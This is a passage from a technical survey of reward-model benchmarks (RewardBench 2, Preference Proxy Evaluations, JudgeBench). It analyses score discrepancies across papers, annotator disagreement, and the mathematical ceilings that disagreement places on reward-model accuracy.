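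For each safety item, the right response is a full or partial refusal, and the three wrong responses comply. A reward model that favoured refusals regardless of the prompt could therefore do well on these items. Malik and colleagues write that they checked all of them by hand. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, report that only about half were checked by hand, although Sander Land worked on both papers.

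The wrong responses in the focus domain are off-topic because they answer versions of the user's prompt that a language model slightly rewrote. For example, one prompt is about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, but its wrong responses discuss the bombings' effects on international relations, the environment and American public opinion.

Only the precise instructions, mathematics and ties domains have labels based on a program, a checked answer or a known list of right answers. They contain 445 prompts, or 24 percent of the benchmark, but make up half of the overall score because every domain has equal weight.

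### How the Ties score works

The Ties domain asks questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another. For a given prompt, let $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest scores among the right answers, and $w_{\max}$ the highest score among the wrong ones. The domain's score is a weighted combination of two tests:

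$$s_{\min} > w_{\max} \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_{\min} - w_{\max} > s_{\max} - s_{\min}$$

Suppose a reward model gives 3.0 to red, 2.6 to green, 2.5 to violet and 1.4 to brown. The lowest-scoring right answer is 1.1 above brown, while the right answers differ by at most 0.5, so the model passes both tests. If red scored 4.5 instead, the right answers would differ by up to 2.0. The ranking would still be correct, but the model would fail the test on margins.

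The margins matter in reinforcement learning because, with the higher score for red, a policy model would gain more reward by switching from violet to red than from brown to violet. Training could then make it answer "red" nearly every time, although all seven colours are right.

### Scores on RewardBench 2

The table gives selected rows from the revised paper. All figures are best-of-four accuracies except those for Ties and the average.

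| Model | Focus | Safety | Factuality | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 96.7 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 96.8 | 91.3 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| PGRM | 94.2 | 92.9 | 79.4 | 74.0 | 50.6 | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted (for comparison) | 80.5 | 88.1 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
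| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 96.4 | 94.0 | 79.9 | 77.0 | 50.0 | 72.9 | 78.4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 95.4 | 95.8 | 78.5 | 70.0 | 37.2 | 83.2 | 76.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.2 | 94.2 | 73.7 | 70.5 | 40.3 | 82.6 | 75.8 |

The top model fails on 8 of 495 focus prompts and 15 of 450 safety prompts. It fails on 73 of 475 factuality prompts, 41 of 183 mathematics prompts and 54 of 160 precise-instruction prompts. Counting every prompt equally would raise its average from 84.1 to about 88.7, because focus and safety, the two easiest domains, contain half of the prompts. According to the paper's introduction, leading models score below 40 percent on precise instructions and below 70 percent on mathematics, but the revised table includes higher scores in both domains.

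Some of these differences are uncertain because the domains are small. On precise instructions, which has 160 prompts, the top model's score of 66.3 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points, so its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro could be chance. Gemini's 12-point lead in mathematics is less likely to be chance. Gemini, which has no special training as a reward model, does best on problems that require working out an answer and worst, relative to the other models, on staying on topic.

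The top model's lead also calls for some caution, because the benchmark's labels, or similar data, may have influenced its training. Land and Bikel found that the model agreed with 78 percent of the labels they flagged as probably wrong, compared with 38 percent for other reward models.

Malik and colleagues report that reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, but part of the drop comes from the change from pairs to best-of-four. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 had an accuracy of 79.7 percent on RewardBench 2 when it was scored as pairs, and 93.9 percent on RewardBench. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a best-of-four average of 71.8 for the same model on RewardBench 2. Of the 22 points the model loses, roughly 14 would therefore come from harder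 material and 8 from the format. The split is approximate, partly because the Ties subset has its own scoring rule.

A September 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues covers 21 models. Its highest RewardBench 2 average is 78.2, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The leader from the revised paper is not among the 21, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether any newer model has passed 84.1.

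Generative reward models that reason at length also score low on precise instructions. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) lists nine of them. The best, a 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, scores 36.9 percent on precise instructions and 79.2 percent on focus. Five of the nine score below the chance level of 25 percent on precise instructions, probably in part because ties and unusable judgements count as errors.

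### Thirty-two attempts at the same question

In most of RewardBench 2, a reward model can score higher by recognising which language model wrote a response, because stronger models are right more often. Frick and colleagues prevented this in the correctness half of Preference Proxy Evaluations by having one language model answer the same question 32 times.

The researchers took questions from five benchmarks with objective checks: MMLU-Pro for general knowledge, MATH for mathematics, GPQA for science, MBPP-Plus for code and IFEval for explicit instructions. Four language models of moderate ability answered up to 500 questions from each benchmark. The researchers dropped questions that a model got right less than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of the time, with exceptions for benchmarks that have few answer options. They then sampled up to 128 of the remaining questions per model and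 benchmark. This gave 2,555 sets of 32 responses, or 81,760 responses.

The selection makes the test hard. The language model answers every remaining question correctly in some attempts and incorrectly in others, so its wrong answers are natural mistakes in the same style as its right ones. The selection also removes most easy questions, on which a reward model would make few errors. To measure pairwise accuracy, the researchers drew five pairs of one right and one wrong response from each set.

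| Scorer, 2024 | Knowledge | Mathematics | Science | Code | Instructions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 77% | 79% | 59% | 68% | 62% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5, prompted (for comparison) | 81% | 86% | 63% | 54% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 62% | 68% | 55% | 74% | 62% | 64% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 68% | 70% | 57% | 58% | 62% | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 70% | 65% | 57% | 49% | 63% | 61% |
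| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 54% | 63% | 53% | 59% | 54% | 56% |
| Length-only baseline | 48% | 50% | 48% | 31% | 52% | 46% |

No reward model exceeded 59 percent accuracy on the science questions. These are graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and some responses reach the right option by guessing, so part of the shortfall may come from labels that don't reflect the quality of the reasoning.

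The code column shows that a simple rule can do about as well as a trained reward model. Always picking the longer response was right in 31 percent of the code pairs, so always picking the shorter one would have been right in about 69 percent. Only OffsetBias, at 74 percent, clearly beat that. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, with 340 billion parameters, did no better than chance.

Most later scores are in the same range. Among the 19 trained reward models in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the median score on the correctness half is 60.7 percent. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scores 75.1 percent, and the next best scores 64.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues report scores between 56.8 and 63.3 percent on the same half for three generative reward models from other developers. On both halves combined, they report 64.8 percent for their own model and 76.4 percent for Gemini-3-Flash.

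In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on signs of satisfaction or annoyance in users' follow-up messages instead of on preference pairs. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.6 percent on the correctness half, just ahead of INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B at 64.4 percent. The paper describes these scores as best-of-N selection results, but its figures for four older models match Frick and colleagues' pairwise accuracies to within rounding. The two scores may therefore be different measures, one best-of-N and the other pairwise.

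### JudgeBench and repeated baselines

JudgeBench contains pairs of responses to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. According to Land and Bikel, the knowledge labels come from the MMLU-Pro answer key, the reasoning and mathematics labels from known answers in a benchmark called LiveBench, and the code labels from unit tests. A language model then checks the automatic result, and knowledge pairs are removed if the program and the language model disagree. These labels come close to strictly verified correctness.

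The benchmark is small. Land and Bikel analysed 249 of its pairs, and at that sample size an accuracy of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 6 points.

| Model | Type | JudgeBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 73.4% |
| F/S-RM-Qwen3-8B-Hybrid | Generative, reasons when unsure | 73.0% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Scalar | 65.8% |
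| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Scalar | 62.9% |
| J1-Llama-70B | Generative | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted (for comparison) | General model | 59.8% |

Wu and colleagues, who developed F/S-RM, report all the figures in the table but may not have measured them all. Four older reward models have identical JudgeBench scores in their paper, in *WildReward*, and in *Diffusion Reward Models*. Wang and colleagues state that they took baseline results from the paper that introduced Skywork-Reward-V2 wherever it reported them, and the other two groups probably did the same. If so, each matching score comes from a single measurement and should not count as three independent confirmations.

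Skywork-Reward-V2's scores of 73.4 percent on JudgeBench and 75.1 percent on the correctness half of Preference Proxy Evaluations also appear to be the developer's own results. Its RewardBench 2 score can at least be cross-checked, since Malik and colleagues report 78.4 for the Qwen3-8B version and Wang and colleagues report 78.2.

When papers report different scores for the same model, the gaps are large. Wu and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both report that ArmoRM scores 59.7 percent on JudgeBench, but Wang and colleagues report 53.2 percent. DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a generative reward model, scores 69.0 percent in one table and 63.0 percent in another. Because scores on nominally identical tests can differ by 6 points, it is unwise to rank models whose scores are closer than that.

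Comparisons within a single paper are safer. Wu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.1 percent when it chose a response immediately and 72.4 percent when it reasoned first. In Liu and Wang's results, the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored 75.8 percent on JudgeBench's reasoning pairs when built from a language model specialised in reasoning, and 65.1 percent when built from an ordinary one. On the knowledge pairs, the difference was only 2.6 points. At 7 billion parameters, the reasoning version scored lower than the ordinary one, 49.7 percent to 58.4 percent.

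### The same reward models on human choices and on correctness

In 2024, Athene-RM-70B was the most accurate reward model on both halves of Preference Proxy Evaluations (human votes and correctness), and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was the least accurate on both. The order of the other models differed considerably between the two halves. OffsetBias, for example, was less accurate than the length-only baseline on human votes but came second among reward models on correctness.

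The 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues covers more models. The table shows some of the largest differences in each direction and a few typical cases.

| Reward model | Human votes | Correctness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 75.1% | +4.5 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.2% | 64.1% | +4.9 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 52.3% | 54.8% | +2.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.6% | 61.4% | +0.8 |
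| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 64.2% | 63.2% | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 64.7% | 59.8% | −4.9 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 61.8% | 56.4% | −5.4 |

The 19 trained reward models have a mean accuracy of 61.7 percent on human votes and 61.6 percent on correctness. Ten do better on correctness and nine on human votes, so these results are not evidence that reward models in general predict people's choices more accurately than they identify correct answers.

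The same accuracy can reflect different performance on human choices and on correctness, because disagreement among voters limits how accurately any reward model could predict their choices. When the test is correctness, nearly all of the 38-point shortfall from 100% comes from the reward model's own errors, and the rest comes from flawed labels and lucky guesses.

Accuracy on human votes is also a poor guide to accuracy on verified answers when choosing among typical reward models. The correlation between the two is 0.73 across the 19 models, but this depends almost entirely on the best and worst models. Without Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and QRM-Gemma-2-27B, the correlation among the other 17 is 0.05.

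Malik and colleagues tested 17 of their own reward models on both halves and found a correlation of 0.93 between the two accuracies. Three of the models were deliberately bad ones included as controls, and without them the correlation is 0.63. The other 14 share much of their training data and come from a few closely related language models, which may explain why their accuracies are more strongly correlated than those of models from many developers.

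A reward model that scores high on one correctness test may not do so on another. QRM-Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward both average 76.7 on RewardBench 2, but on the correctness half of Preference Proxy Evaluations, QRM scores 54.8 percent and Nemotron 63.2 percent. Much of QRM's RewardBench 2 average comes from safety and focus, which have no counterpart in Preference Proxy Evaluations. An error in running QRM could also explain why its score there is so close to chance.

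The results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B suggest real progress on both halves of Preference Proxy Evaluations, human votes and correctness, but the gain on human votes may not carry over to new votes. The reward model scored 70.6 percent on the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations but only 61.9 percent on those in *DualEval*. The *DualEval* votes may be harder to predict because they concern other language models, or the reward model may have been trained on the older, public votes. It scored 75.1 percent on correctness, but this report has no similar test of correctness on new questions.

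Zhang and colleagues showed that training can improve one kind of accuracy while reducing the other. They pooled items from five benchmarks and sorted them into preference and correctness groups using each benchmark's own descriptions. They trained one generative reward model to compare responses on many qualities, such as clarity and tone, and another to solve the task before judging the responses.

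| Written judgements in training | Preference items | Correctness items |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| Covering many qualities | 69.3% | 70.2% |
| Solving the task first | 65.9% | 72.8% |

The changes are small, but they go in opposite directions. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, both models reached 71.0 percent on preference items. On correctness items, the model that solved the task before judging the responses reached 77.7 percent, while the model that compared many qualities reached only 71.5 percent. The conflict between the two goals therefore depends on the training method.

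Land and Bikel approached the comparison statistically, with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. The chance that model $m$ gets item $i$ right is

$$P = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ the item's difficulty. The value $a_i$ controls how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger models, and $c_i$ and $d_i$ are the chances of success at very low and very high ability.

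They fitted this formula to the answers of 114 models on 19,164 items. They then held the item values fixed, estimated each model's ability on each part of the benchmarks separately, and subtracted that model's average. A positive result means the model does better on that part than its overall ability would suggest, even if other models do better.

Only six of the 114 models were dedicated reward models. They did relatively well on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and relatively badly on multiple-choice versions of the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. The typical deviation was 0.2 to 0.5 times the standard deviation of ability across all models. Land and Bikel conclude that reward models specialise in stylistic preference over factual knowledge.

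The labels don't fully support that conclusion. Land and Bikel call the first four benchmarks preference benchmarks, but most of their labels come from answer keys, unit tests, deliberate errors or language-model judges, and few record a person's free choice. The six models may simply be better at comparing full responses, like those in their training data, than at choosing among answer options. Six models are also too few to show how reward models behave in general.

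## How far people disagree and what accuracy that allows

Even a perfect reward model would miss some human choices, because people often disagree about which of two responses is better. Published agreement rates for preference data mostly lie between 60 and 76 percent. A reward model's accuracy can be higher than the agreement rate. If two annotators agree on 73 percent of pairs, for example, a model could match up to 83.9 percent of one annotator's choices, and its accuracy could be higher still if each test label combines several people's votes.

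### How often two annotators agree

The most cited agreement rates come from three early datasets. Wang and colleagues give about 63 percent for Anthropic's conversations, citing Anthropic's 2022 paper. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites OpenAI's papers for 73 percent on general instructions and 76 percent on summaries. It describes the 73 percent as agreement between annotators, but the 76 percent as people's agreement with the labels already collected. The rate was lower for summaries of news articles, where OpenAI's annotators agreed with one another on 66.9 percent of pairs.

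*DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) cites annotator agreement of 60 to 75 percent from earlier work and reports 74 percent for a new collection of 21,680 items, nearly all in Chinese. Two annotators judged each item, then discussed their differences until they reached a final ranking.

Newer datasets keep each annotator's vote, so researchers can see how disagreement is distributed. In MultiPref, several annotators judged each pair of responses on a five-step scale. Wang and colleagues found that annotators favored different responses in 45.6 percent of examples when judging overall preference and in 42.8 percent when judging helpfulness. On harmlessness, they agreed completely in 87.1 percent of examples, perhaps because both responses were usually harmless.

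MultiPref's 45.6 percent is higher than the rate at which two people would disagree, because each extra annotator makes a split more likely. If four annotators each had an 86 percent chance of siding with the majority, they would split on about 45 percent of pairs, yet any two of them would agree on 76 percent. MultiPref's figure is therefore compatible with the older agreement rates.

Wang and colleagues also examined HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the HelpSteer series, in which multiple annotators rated individual responses from 0 to 4. The annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points on 43.5 percent of responses, and their correctness ratings differed by that much on 42.0 percent. Correctness is rarely a matter of taste, so some of this disagreement probably comes from mistakes or from different uses of the scale. Wang and colleagues describe the disagreement remaining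 in HelpSteer3-Preference as substantial even after careful filtering.

### Why annotators differ

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the causes of disagreement into data factors, such as ambiguous prompts; task factors, such as unclear instructions; and annotator factors, such as different tastes or mistakes. These factors can combine, for example when people from different backgrounds read an ambiguous sentence differently. The paper also separates systematic from random variation, because a model can learn only the systematic kind.

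*Diverging Preferences* (2024) lists causes of disagreement in preference labels, drawn from 100 examples of disagreement in each of two datasets. Three of its authors then labelled 50 new examples from each dataset to check that they could apply the list consistently. People disagreed over how long a response should be and how to organise it. Some preferred a response written for a user with a different background or different goals. On other requests, the choice depended on personal taste.

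Refusals were another frequent cause of disagreement. Annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should refuse a request, either on safety grounds or because it lacked the ability. They also disagreed when both responses refused and differed only in how they did so.

Length preferences show how a systematic cause of disagreement can still limit accuracy. Earlier research had found that annotators as a group favour longer responses, but *Diverging Preferences* found that individuals often want different lengths. A reward model can learn the group's average preference, but it cannot adjust for who labels a given pair without some information about that person.

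Clearer instructions may reduce disagreement. Quan divided 200 pairs of creative texts into two groups of 100. In the first group, three annotators simply chose the better text in each pair. In the second, they scored each text on five criteria, such as readability and logic, before choosing. Agreement on the better text was higher in the second group, though part of the difference could be chance because the groups were small and contained different pairs.

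Instructions may also hide disagreement about what a word means. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives "helpful" as an example. One annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each can apply their own reading consistently, so asking the same person twice would not reveal the disagreement.

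### Whether people repeat their own choices

A person who chose differently each time they saw the same pair of responses would be as hard to predict as two people who disagreed. Preference datasets rarely show an annotator the same pair twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets in which people give ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rate chatbots' responses, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful prompts are.

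PluriHarms gives the clearer result. Its 100 annotators rated three pairs of prompts for harmfulness that the researchers considered paraphrases. The two ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8 percent of 281 comparisons, but by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent. In four other pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful, but annotators rated the other more than 15 points higher in 7.9 percent of 392 comparisons. These reversals are the nearest equivalent to an inconsistent choice, although they concern prompts, not responses.

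The PRISM figures are harder to interpret. The paper reports that the same person's ratings of near-identical items differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (19.9 percent), and by 23.7 points on average across all 683. Both can be true only if the 136 inconsistent cases differ by at least 59 points on average. But 44 of them involve exactly the same prompt and response, and those differ by only 35 points on average. The real rate of inconsistency may be higher than 19.9 percent, as the paper's median rate per annotator, 56.4 percent, also suggests.

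The researchers selected these 44 exact repeats for being inconsistent, so they do not show how often people repeat a rating. One annotator rated the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the cases to people answering without any real opinion, and 14 to people forming a preference on the spot from whatever seemed relevant at the time. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced or evasive, and one annotator rated it 87 and then 54.

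The researchers found inconsistencies even among annotators who passed attention checks, so inattention doesn't seem to fully explain them. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. People may also be more consistent when choosing between two responses on the same screen than when rating a response out of 100, so the rating results could overstate how unstable pairwise choices are.

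### From agreement to an accuracy ceiling

Disagreement among annotators limits how accurate a reward model can be. Let $m$ be the share of annotators who prefer the more popular response in a pair, so $m$ is at least one half. A reward model that scores that response higher agrees with a randomly chosen annotator with probability $m$. Scoring the other response higher cannot improve on this, because the probability of agreement would be $1-m$. The accuracy ceiling $C$ is therefore the average of $m$ over all test pairs.

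Two randomly chosen annotators agree when both prefer the popular response or both prefer the other one. The agreement rate $A$ is the average over all pairs of

$$m^2 + (1-m)^2 = 2m^2 - 2m + 1$$

On any single pair, $m$ exceeds the agreement rate by $(2m-1)(1-m)$, which is never negative when $m$ is at least one half. The ceiling is therefore at least as high as the agreement rate.

For the upper limit, it helps to rewrite the agreement formula as

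$$2m^2 - 2m + 1 = \frac{1 + (2m-1)^2}{2}$$

The average of $(2m-1)^2$ is thus $2A-1$. The average of a set of numbers cannot exceed the square root of the average of their squares, so the average of $2m-1$ is at most $\sqrt{2A-1}$. Together, the two limits are

$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

With an agreement rate of 73 percent, the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is between 73 and 83.9 percent, depending on how disagreement is spread across pairs. The ceiling is lowest, and equals the agreement rate, if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on all the others. People would then be unanimous on 46 percent of pairs. A perfect reward model would match every label on those pairs and half the labels on the other 54 percent, for a total of 73 percent. The ceiling is highest if people divide in the same proportion on every pair. That proportion would be 83.9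 to 16.1, so a reward model that always chose the response most people preferred would match 83.9 percent of labels.

| Labels | Agreement rate | Ceiling against one annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conversations | 63% | 63% to 75.5% |
| OpenAI's news summaries | 66.9% | 66.9% to 79.1% |
| OpenAI's general instructions | 73% | 73% to 83.9% |
| Quan's Chinese collection | 74% | 74% to 84.6% |
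| OpenAI's summaries, as cited by Shen and colleagues | 76% | 76% to 86.1% |

Real data probably lie between the two ends, since some pairs have an obvious winner and others divide people to varying degrees. The range can be wide enough to change how good a reward model appears. InstructGPT's reward model matched 72.4 percent of labels from the annotators whose labels it was trained on. With an agreement rate of 73 percent between annotators, it could have been anywhere from less than one point to 11.5 points below the highest possible accuracy.

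Lambert and colleagues cite accuracy ceilings of 60 to 70 percent for older test sets. These figures are similar to published agreement rates. If they are agreement rates, the true ceilings could be as high as 72.4 to 81.6 percent.

A similar confusion affects estimates of how noisy preference data is. Quan concludes from agreement rates of 60 to 75 percent that at least 25 percent of the data is noise. But when two annotators disagree, only one of them goes against the majority. At an agreement rate of 75 percent, between 14.6 and 25 percent of labels go against the majority, so 25 percent is the maximum noise in this sense, not the minimum.

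### Beating the agreement rate

A reward model's accuracy can exceed the agreement rate between annotators without the model judging responses better than people do. Suppose that in every pair, 80 percent of people prefer the same response. Two annotators then agree 68 percent of the time, because each is in the minority on a fifth of the pairs. A reward model that always picks the majority's choice matches 80 percent of labels. A person could also score 80 percent by predicting what most people would choose instead of giving their own preference.

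Work in other fields also suggests that a model can score above the rate at which annotators agree. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) cites simulations by Richie and colleagues (2022) in which this happened. Scoring above the agreement rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a reward model outperforms people. To test that claim, researchers could have both people and the reward model predict a new annotator's choices, or test both on verified answers.

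The formula also applies to one person's repeated choices, where $m$ is the chance that the person picks the response they choose more often. If someone repeats 82 percent of their choices, the highest possible accuracy is between 82 and 90 percent, even for a reward model trained to predict that person alone.

### What the ceiling assumes

The derivation assumes that annotators label independently, that they all come from the same pool, and that they cannot declare a tie.

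Annotators' choices are not independent if they discuss a pair before labelling it, and their agreement rate then overstates how well anyone could predict a new person's choice. Shared habits do not break the independence assumption, but they can raise the accuracy ceiling by making choices more predictable without making them better. For example, if many annotators pick the longer response when they are unsure, they agree more often, and a reward model can get closer to the ceiling by favouring length.

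If the agreement rate comes from one group and the test labels from another, the range may not hold. Even removing some annotators from a pool can change the majority verdict. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts, so inconsistency in this case did not cancel out as random noise would.

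When two annotators both declare a tie, they agree with each other, but no ranking by a reward model can match their label. Researchers usually drop ties from the test, which leaves pairs with clearer preferences. They then have to calculate the agreement rate from the remaining votes too, or their estimate of the accuracy ceiling will be too low or too high.

### Majority labels

When several people vote on each pair and the majority decides the label, individual disagreements partly cancel out. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer the popular response and three of them vote. The popular response wins if all three choose it (probability 0.512) or if exactly two do (0.384). It therefore wins 89.6 percent of the time, which raises the accuracy ceiling from the 80 percent possible with a single vote.

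| Share preferring the popular response | Ceiling, one vote | Ceiling, three votes | Ceiling, five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

Extra votes help most when a fairly clear majority of people prefer one response. Adding votes doesn't help when people are evenly divided, because the majority of any odd number of votes is then a matter of chance.

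Labeling each pair by majority vote also raises the measured accuracy of imperfect reward models. If 80 percent of people preferred the more popular response in each pair, a reward model that picked that response in 85 percent of pairs would match 71 percent of single labels and 77.7 percent of three-vote majorities. If researchers kept only the pairs on which all three voters agreed, the accuracy ceiling would be 98.5 percent, but they would discard 48 percent of the pairs.

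Disagreement in the training data lowers measured accuracy less than disagreement in the test data does. Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 30 percent of the training pairs from four datasets. Reward models trained on the altered data reached 79 to 95 percent of their best accuracy. Swapping 30 percent of labels at random brings preferences closer to an even split but does not reverse them. If 80 percent of labels favoured a response before the swaps, 62 percent favour it afterwards. The reward model becomes less confident but still tends to score the right response higher.

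### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

Researchers cannot observe $m$ directly, and estimating it by the share of votes that went to the winning response gives too high a figure on average when there are few votes. If people are evenly divided on a pair, three voters will be unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the winning share averages 75 percent even though the true ceiling for that pair is 50 percent.

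This problem affects *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a study in which ten professional designers compared graphic designs from four image generators. Two groups of five judged the designs on nine criteria in total, such as typography and colour. Although the study concerns images, its votes show how much the choice of method matters. The designers split three to two on 46.6 percent of pairs, split four to one on 36.1 percent, and were unanimous on 17.3 percent.

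Zhu and colleagues report a ceiling of 74.1 percent, which they describe as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. But their formula calculates the majority's share of all five votes, so each designer's own vote helps decide the majority. The same formula would give a ceiling of 68.8 percent if the designers voted at random. Comparing each designer with only the other four, and counting a two-to-two tie as half a match, lowers the reported ceiling to 60.2 percent.

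Agreement between two designers does not have this upward bias. Two randomly chosen designers agree on all unanimous pairs, 60 percent of four-to-one pairs, and 40 percent of three-to-two pairs, which makes 57.6 percent overall. The accuracy ceiling against one new designer from the same pool is therefore between 57.6 and 69.5 percent.

With five votes on each pair, the way the votes split also indicates where in that range the ceiling lies. Each row of the table has the same agreement rate.

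| Pattern of disagreement | Unanimous | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity on some pairs, even division on the rest | 20.5% | 26.5% | 53.0% |
| Same division on every pair | 16.5% | 38.6% | 44.9% |
| Designers' actual votes | 17.3% | 36.1% | 46.6% |

The actual votes are much closer to the second row, so the highest possible accuracy against one designer is probably only a little below 69.5 percent. Under the same pattern, a model could match the majority of five votes on up to 83 percent of pairs. Zhu and colleagues trained a small reward model on the designers' choices, and it matched the five-vote majority on 61.1 percent of pairs. That is well below 83 percent, but about as often as one designer matches the majority of the other four.

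Preference data for text could be analysed this way wherever each pair has several votes, but with only a few votes, the result can depend heavily on the statistical method. Inoshita estimated how much of the error in classifying the emotions in short comments came from disagreement among annotators. With about 3.4 labels per comment and seven classes, estimates of the lowest possible error rate ranged from 25.8 to 39.1 percent, depending on the method. The only firm conclusion was that, on a more conservative estimate, disagreement accounted for at least about 33 percent of one classifier's errors.

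### Cyclic and group-dependent preferences

The ceiling treats each pair separately, but a scalar reward model has to rank all responses in a single order. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that people's preferences can instead form a cycle when they judge different pairs by different qualities. Someone might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for tone.

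A group can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A model that could choose separately for each pair could match 66.7 percent of individual choices. A model that gives each response a single score has to go against the majority on at least one pair, which limits its accuracy to 55.6 percent.

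The designers' votes suggest that such cycles have a small effect on average. Majority preferences among the four designs contained a cycle on 6 to 15 percent of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21 percent if votes were random. Four responses can always be ranked so that at most one of the six pairs contradicts the majority. The cycles would therefore lower the accuracy a scalar reward model can reach against the majority labels by at most 1 to 2.5 percentage points. The effect may be different for text, and some of the observed cycles probably occurred by chance because there were only five votes.

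The low rate of cycles does not adequately support Zhu and colleagues' further conclusion that the designers do not form groups with opposing tastes. If three designers ranked the four outputs in one order and two ranked them in the reverse order, the majority would always follow the larger group and no cycle would appear.

Opposing preferences among annotators can greatly reduce the highest accuracy a reward model can reach. If half of annotators always prefer the shorter response and half always prefer the longer one, a reward model with no information about the annotator can match only 50 percent of labels. If the model were also given the annotator's group, it could match all of them.

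Finding such groups from ordinary preference data is difficult, because an even split of votes looks the same whether two groups have opposite tastes or everyone is undecided. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof by Qin and colleagues that choices between two responses cannot reveal hidden types of annotators, and that rankings of three or more are needed.

Adjusting a reward model's scores for individual annotators can reduce prediction error without improving pairwise accuracy. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, rescaled one reward model's scores for each of 1,394 PRISM participants, since some people give higher ratings or use more of the scale. The rescaled scores predicted participants' ratings with 8.6 percent less error than a single adjustment for everyone. Pairwise accuracy stayed at 68.3 percent, because multiplying all of a person's scores by a positive number and adding a constant cannot change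 which of two responses scores higher. Adjusting for individuals can improve pairwise accuracy only if the model then ranks responses differently for different people.

Demographic data may not be enough for that. Raj tested whether six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, explained how participants' scales differed. Only gender had a clear effect, and it accounted for 1.8 percent of the variation in one of the two adjustments. Raj's method does not measure whether demographic groups prefer different responses.

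### Predicting a range of rewards

Some researchers predict a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single score. A distribution can distinguish a response that half of people love and half dislike from one that everyone finds mediocre, whereas the Bradley-Terry model can give both the same score.

The simplest version predicts a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, which describes how much people's opinions of the response vary. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use a normal distribution for each response, so the chance that a person prefers the first of two responses is

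$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$
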